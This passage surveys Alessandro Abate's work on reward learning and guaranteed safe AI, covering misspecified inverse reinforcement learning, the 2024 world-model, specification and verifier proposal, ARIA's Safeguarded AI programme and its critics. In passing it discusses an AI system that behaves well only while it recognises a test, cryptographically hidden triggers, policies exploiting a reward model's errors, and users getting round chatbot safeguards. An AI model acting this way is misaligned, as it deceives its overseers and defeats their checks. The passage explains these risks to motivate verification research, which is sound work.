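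None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with a factor of 0.5 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.5 in two steps, which is worth 1.5 × 0.5² = 0.375 to them. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers from this choice that the later reward, multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, is at most 1, so the reward itself is at most about 1.23. The inferred rewards predict this person's choice correctly, but they give the wrong ranking if a machine then plans with a factor of 0.9. Under the true rewards, waiting is the better option, at 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.215 against 1, while the inferred rewards never rank waiting above taking the reward now.

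Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong beliefs about how actions change the world. Both results concern exact equivalence, so they leave open whether a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the error in the inferred reward and conclude that even mild misspecification can make it large.

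### Ambiguous rewards and tasks that rewards cannot express

Even when the behavioural model is correct, many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, a problem known as partial identifiability. In 2023, Skalse, Abate and three colleagues worked out which rewards each kind of data fails to distinguish. The ambiguity may be harmless in the environment where the person was observed. But Skalse and Abate show that none of the three standard behavioural models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the environment's dynamics or the discount factor then changes.

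This ambiguity also makes rewards hard to compare, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the agent's decisions. STARC metrics, which Skalse, Abate and colleagues published in 2024, remove such irrelevant differences before measuring the distance between two reward functions. This distance puts an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct.

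Some tasks have no suitable Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that this is true of many tasks that involve balancing several objectives or avoiding risk. It is also true of many tasks about what the agent could do, such as "always remain able to return to the start", which doesn't require the agent to ever go back.

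One alternative is to put objectives in strict order. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Lewis Hammond, Charlie Griffin and Abate train agents to maximise one reward first and use the next only to choose among policies that do equally well on the first. Hammond, Abate and others developed causal models of games for working out how players would act if someone changed the rules or fixed one player's decision.

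### Reward models trained on human preferences

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers, and a network learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers usually assume that the probability of picking an answer depends on the difference between the two scores, following the Boltzmann formula for two options.

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness extends to this setting because it allows any data that a reward function could generate. Their theorems do not automatically apply, since they concern a person's policy in a finite Markov decision process. The discount example has no direct counterpart when the model gives one score to a complete answer, because there is no delay between rewards. The example could become relevant again if people judge parts of an AI agent's long task.

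More generally, collecting more comparisons cannot by itself correct a wrong assumption about the people who make them, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data. If those people tend to prefer confident answers but the developers assume they prefer correct ones, a perfectly fitted model will reward confidence.

A 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang, Abate, Forré, Krueger and Skalse, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, applies more directly. It proves that a reward model's low training error does not guarantee a good policy. A reward model might badly overrate one answer in 10,000 and still have a tiny average error, but a chatbot trained to maximise its score could learn to always give that answer. The proof shows only that this can happen, so developers cannot use it to predict how often it will happen with a particular model.

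### Students and co-authors in AI safety

Skalse completed his Oxford doctorate in 2025, and the University of Oxford's *Joar Skalse* page lists Abate as his supervisor. As a student, he was a joint lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he writes that his doctoral research mainly aimed to give reward learning a theoretical foundation. He then co-founded a startup, Deducto, and served as its chief executive. He is now a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety at King's College London, according to its *Joar Skalse* page. Hammond, who also did doctoral research at Oxford, became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems and people.

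## The guaranteed safe AI proposal, Abate's own position and the objections

FOSSIL and Abate's other tools each prove properties of one kind of system. In May 2024 he co-authored a much broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In it, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they would require developers to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. "Guaranteed safe AI" is their name for a family of approaches that could supply this evidence.

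### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Every approach in the family has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier determines how far the system meets the specification in the world model. Without a world model, one can check only the system's outputs, but most harm comes from their effects. For example, the command "open valve 3" may be harmless or deadly, depending on what is in the pipe.

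In the formal definition, the specification gives each combination of a policy and a world model a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. This value might be the probability that nobody gets hurt, and a regulator might accept anything above 0.999999. The world model may return a set of probability distributions for the next state instead of a single one, much as StocHy's interval Markov decision processes do.

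A guaranteed safe system must meet three criteria. Its specification must encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. Its verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. Its world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible by allowing for more than could really happen. The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because one overlooked effect can make a correct proof irrelevant.

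The definition places no conditions on how developers build the AI system. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can approve what it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Middle | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
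| Specification | None | Formal rules for a few limited properties | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10 and put the threshold for strong guarantees at level 8, where one knows after a finite time how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. A method that would cover every case only if it ran for ever reaches level 6. Their definition nevertheless accepts such asymptotic guarantees, so it is looser than their argument for it. They cite the certified reinforcement learning of Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate as an example of the guarantees they have in mind, although its main theorems hold only in the limit.

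### Screening orders for DNA

One of the paper's eight examples is the synthesis of DNA and similar molecules. A laboratory sends a sequence to a manufacturer, which must decide whether to make it. The specification requires rejecting sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and accepting those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that must verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

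Suppose the bound is one in a million and a customer orders the gene for a new enzyme. The verifier must use the world model to prove that the chance of this gene contributing to something harmful is below that bound. Biologists cannot reliably predict what every unfamiliar sequence will do in a human body, so a world model that reflected current knowledge would contain a lot of uncertainty, and the verifier would reject many harmless orders. A customer might also buy innocuous fragments from several manufacturers and join them at home. To account for this, the world model would have to include the other manufacturers' sales.

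Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier goal, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model little more than a description of the machine. The proof would cover software that compares strings of letters and hardware that resists tampering. Engineers could plausibly build this, and it would be useful, but it would not stop anyone from ordering a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

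### The case against relying on tests

Testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. In the worst case, a model may contain a deliberately planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

Tests can still provide estimates of failure rates. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, Dalrymple and colleagues would conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a generous reading of the test, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. The conclusion also depends on driving conditions staying the same. If human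 drivers learn that automated cars always give way and start to bully them, the earlier miles become poor evidence of the failure rate.

A capable AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. More tests of the same kind would not expose this. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect that strong guarantees will need an explicit model of the world. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is good evidence for theory but weaker evidence for proof, since engineers achieved that rate with safety margins and inspections as well as calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues want testing to continue alongside their own approach, as part of a portfolio.

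### Abate's share in the paper

David Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Joar Skalse led the drafting and contributed equally. Six others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, are core authors. Abate is one of nine "contributing authors", and the paper does not assign particular passages to him.

His research is easier to trace in the paper, which cites nine papers he co-wrote. Four of them support the claim that guarantees are achievable: they cover certified reinforcement learning, digital controllers, neural certificates for random systems, and the general framework behind FOSSIL. The other five are about rewards, and Dalrymple and colleagues use them mainly as evidence that specifications are hard to write or learn. None is about the finite abstractions of Abate's early career, although these are among the clearest examples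 of a world model with a known error bound.

### What Abate says about AI risk

In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, Abate explains why he cares about "AI existential safety". Aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure already require safety assurance, he writes, and AI now raises the same need, particularly where machines interact with people. Researchers are studying the problem for single agents such as self-driving cars, and he expects it to become more relevant for systems with several agents, especially if they include humans. Understanding the causes of risk in established engineering fields, he adds, could help prevent "severe and unintended consequences" of AI.

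He is more reserved about extinction. He calls it "admittedly perhaps draconian" to think of existential risks now, but says that engineers and computer scientists should be aware of a "potential future escalation of development and reach of AI systems".

The 2024 paper is more forceful. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise arguments that advanced AI may threaten human survival, call existing attempts to solve the problem unconvincing, and conclude that their approach may be necessary because of the limits of testing and interpretability. Abate's reasons in the profile don't depend on any of this. Somebody who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction could still accept that software flying an aircraft needs a certificate.

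Abate discusses the same engineering problem on a larger scale in more recent remarks, published in the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*. He says engineers must balance the use of rich data and generative models against the need for autonomous systems to be safe. He wants to work with a range of stakeholders on AI safety, up to "cogent issues of actual uptake and governance". His chair comes with a new research initiative that will apply control theory, automata and logic to AI agents.

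### SAINT and the Safeguarded AI programme

Abate also works on guaranteed safety through ARIA, a public agency that funds speculative research. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, an early ARIA planning document, cites his 2021 survey of stochastic hybrid systems. It also cites *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, which he wrote with Thom Badings and others about designing controllers when the model itself is uncertain. The Safeguarded AI programme grew out of this area of research and has a budget of £59 million.

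Abate leads one of its projects, "SAINT: Safe AI ageNTs – Formal certification of AI agents in the world", with a team at Oxford. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists it as active. It belongs to the programme's theory strand, whose teams share the task of defining languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. A program must be able to check each certificate efficiently and confirm that the controller meets its specification in the world model. FOSSIL already produces a controller and a certificate together, but only for a fixed set of specifications and small systems. Mirco Giacobbe, Abate's co-author on supermartingale certificates, leads a separate project in the same strand on extending these certificates to temporal logic.

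The programme's original thesis, written by Dalrymple in early 2024, aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", so that its outputs would take effect only after verification. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, who is also one of the 17 authors, published a revised thesis. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI has progressed faster than expected, so ARIA has moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to tools for modelling and verification. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

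This is a substantial retreat on policy. If no agreement requires verification, developers will use the tools only where a guarantee is worth its cost. Ammann expects them to do so in areas such as balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

Abate's kind of research is still prominent in the revised thesis. Ammann calls neural certificates a promising alternative when a conventional proof may be infeasible, such as for a neural network that controls a power grid. She argues that AI can do the hard work of finding a certificate, while a small, trusted program checks it with far less computation. With FOSSIL, however, checking sometimes took nearly all of the computing time.

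### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the methods structural engineers use to model forces and estimate tolerances in buildings and bridges. He thinks guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond these methods, because its supporters hope to prove that a formal safety specification holds. An engineer can measure a bridge's steel and estimate its traffic, but nobody has equations for the people, companies and governments that an AI assistant with millions of users affects.

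Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. For example, it can contain a set of possible behaviours for a person rather than a single prediction, and the verifier can require the specification to hold for all of them. This works well for a robot that has to avoid a pedestrian who might step in any direction, but less well for a chatbot, because a realistic set includes people who would misuse almost any advice, and then no useful answer passes.

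They also give a formula for when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a policy with a safety proof for *n* steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but less than 0.01% for 10,000. An agent that runs for 10,000 steps needs an ε of about one in a million to reach 99%, and somebody has to justify that figure with evidence from outside the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before it must be verified again, and monitoring it for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

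Another of their replies is that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This inference is shaky because an AI system might need only a good model of a power grid to shut it down, whereas a proof of safety requires a model of everything the system might harm. Humans might also be unable to audit the system's own model.

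Their most persuasive reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A critic can then inspect an assumption about gusts or drivers and show that it is false. This supports writing world models, but it gives no reason to expect them to be accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

### Can anyone specify harm?

*Specifications Don't Exist*, a June 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, concerns ordinary engineering projects, which often lack a precise account of what the system should do. Harm is even harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but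 then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

A simpler measure may track harm well until a powerful system starts to optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from people's behaviour runs into the errors and ambiguities that Skalse and Abate analysed.

The main reply is that a specification can describe the behaviour of the whole system rather than of each part. Nobody can define mathematically what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car must not hit a pedestrian" is a statement about positions and is much easier to formalise. In their driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, and a smaller set of core rules for a backup system to follow in situations the car's designers did not foresee. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement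 of what the AI should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results.

Research on AI agents gives limited support to that last hope. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when language models translate plain instructions into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. The rule "get approval before each payment" might become a formula that is satisfied once the agent has received any approval. A verifier could then prove that the agent obeys the formula even if it makes a hundred unapproved payments. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete its tasks safely.

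The reply therefore works for cars, synthesisers and other systems with a definite job, but it barely addresses the original difficulty for a general assistant. Even a perfect formal language would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Ammann treats this as a separate research problem, and ARIA is funding work on how affected groups could deliberate about specifications and combine conflicting preferences.

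### Can proofs reach large neural networks?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the weights of a large model are intractable to reason about. He also stresses the gaps between a desired property, a specification, the program that implements it, and physical reality. Abate's certificates are not evidence against the point about weights, because their networks have at most hundreds of neurons, while a large language model has billions of weights.

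Dalrymple and colleagues don't need a proof about the weights, however. If a language model translates a program from C to Rust, a verifier can check that the two programs are equivalent, regardless of how the model produced the translation. Developers could also replace parts of a network with conventional software that is easier to verify. Checking outputs is a strong answer for code, designs and plans, which have precise meanings, but checking conversation still requires solving the problem of specifying harm.

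Others have tried to certify large models more directly. According to the abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the major programming languages conference PLDI, new frameworks can certify properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations, with "stronger generalization guarantees" than benchmarks or red-teaming. Such guarantees are usually statistical, like the certificates of Rickard, Abate and Margellos, and have the same weakness against an attacker who searches for failures.

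Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, judge that quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, three core authors of the 2024 proposal, sat on the steering committee.

A more modest use of proofs is to secure the software around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls hold, and that limits on copying data out are reliable. These properties are precise, and engineers can prove them without understanding the model. They restrict what a misbehaving agent can reach, but the agent can still act unwisely within those limits.

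### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialist work. They predicted that AI could automate much of it, and this has happened quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that already tested them automatically.

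*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its sole author used a fleet of AI agents to build a verified computer system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. Expert teams had spent years on earlier verified systems. The author is a specialist in formal methods, though, and does not claim that other researchers could do the same.

These results greatly weaken the old complaint that verification costs too much. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proofs, either, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. A careless or even hostile AI could waste computing time, but it could not make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

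Software is a favourable case, because a program's code is already close to a complete model of what it does. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project funded by the Safeguarded AI programme that is building verified software for running language models. Its researchers have an unusually clear specification, since a language model computes its next word fragment as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof would establish that the software computes this function correctly, but the correct output could still be harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

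For most systems, someone still has to choose the model and the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise a software toolkit and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method valuable, but say such a run does not show that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that the formal model must also match the deployed system, which a proof checker cannot confirm.

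Ammann reaches a similar conclusion for Safeguarded AI. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which people must understand and audit carefully. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and show them to human reviewers.
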